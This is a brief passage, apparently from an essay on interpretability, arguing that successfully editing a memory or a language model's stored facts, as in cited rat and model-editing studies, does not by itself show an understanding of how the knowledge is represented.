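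The experiments only partly support Gurushankar and Grover, who treat skill at editing as proof of an explanation. An explanation would make editing safer, but Nabavi and colleagues turned a fear off and on without knowing everything the rats had learned, and Hase and colleagues changed facts in layers where tracing had not found them. An observer might therefore turn Rufus black in Marta's mind without knowing how her brain represents a colour.
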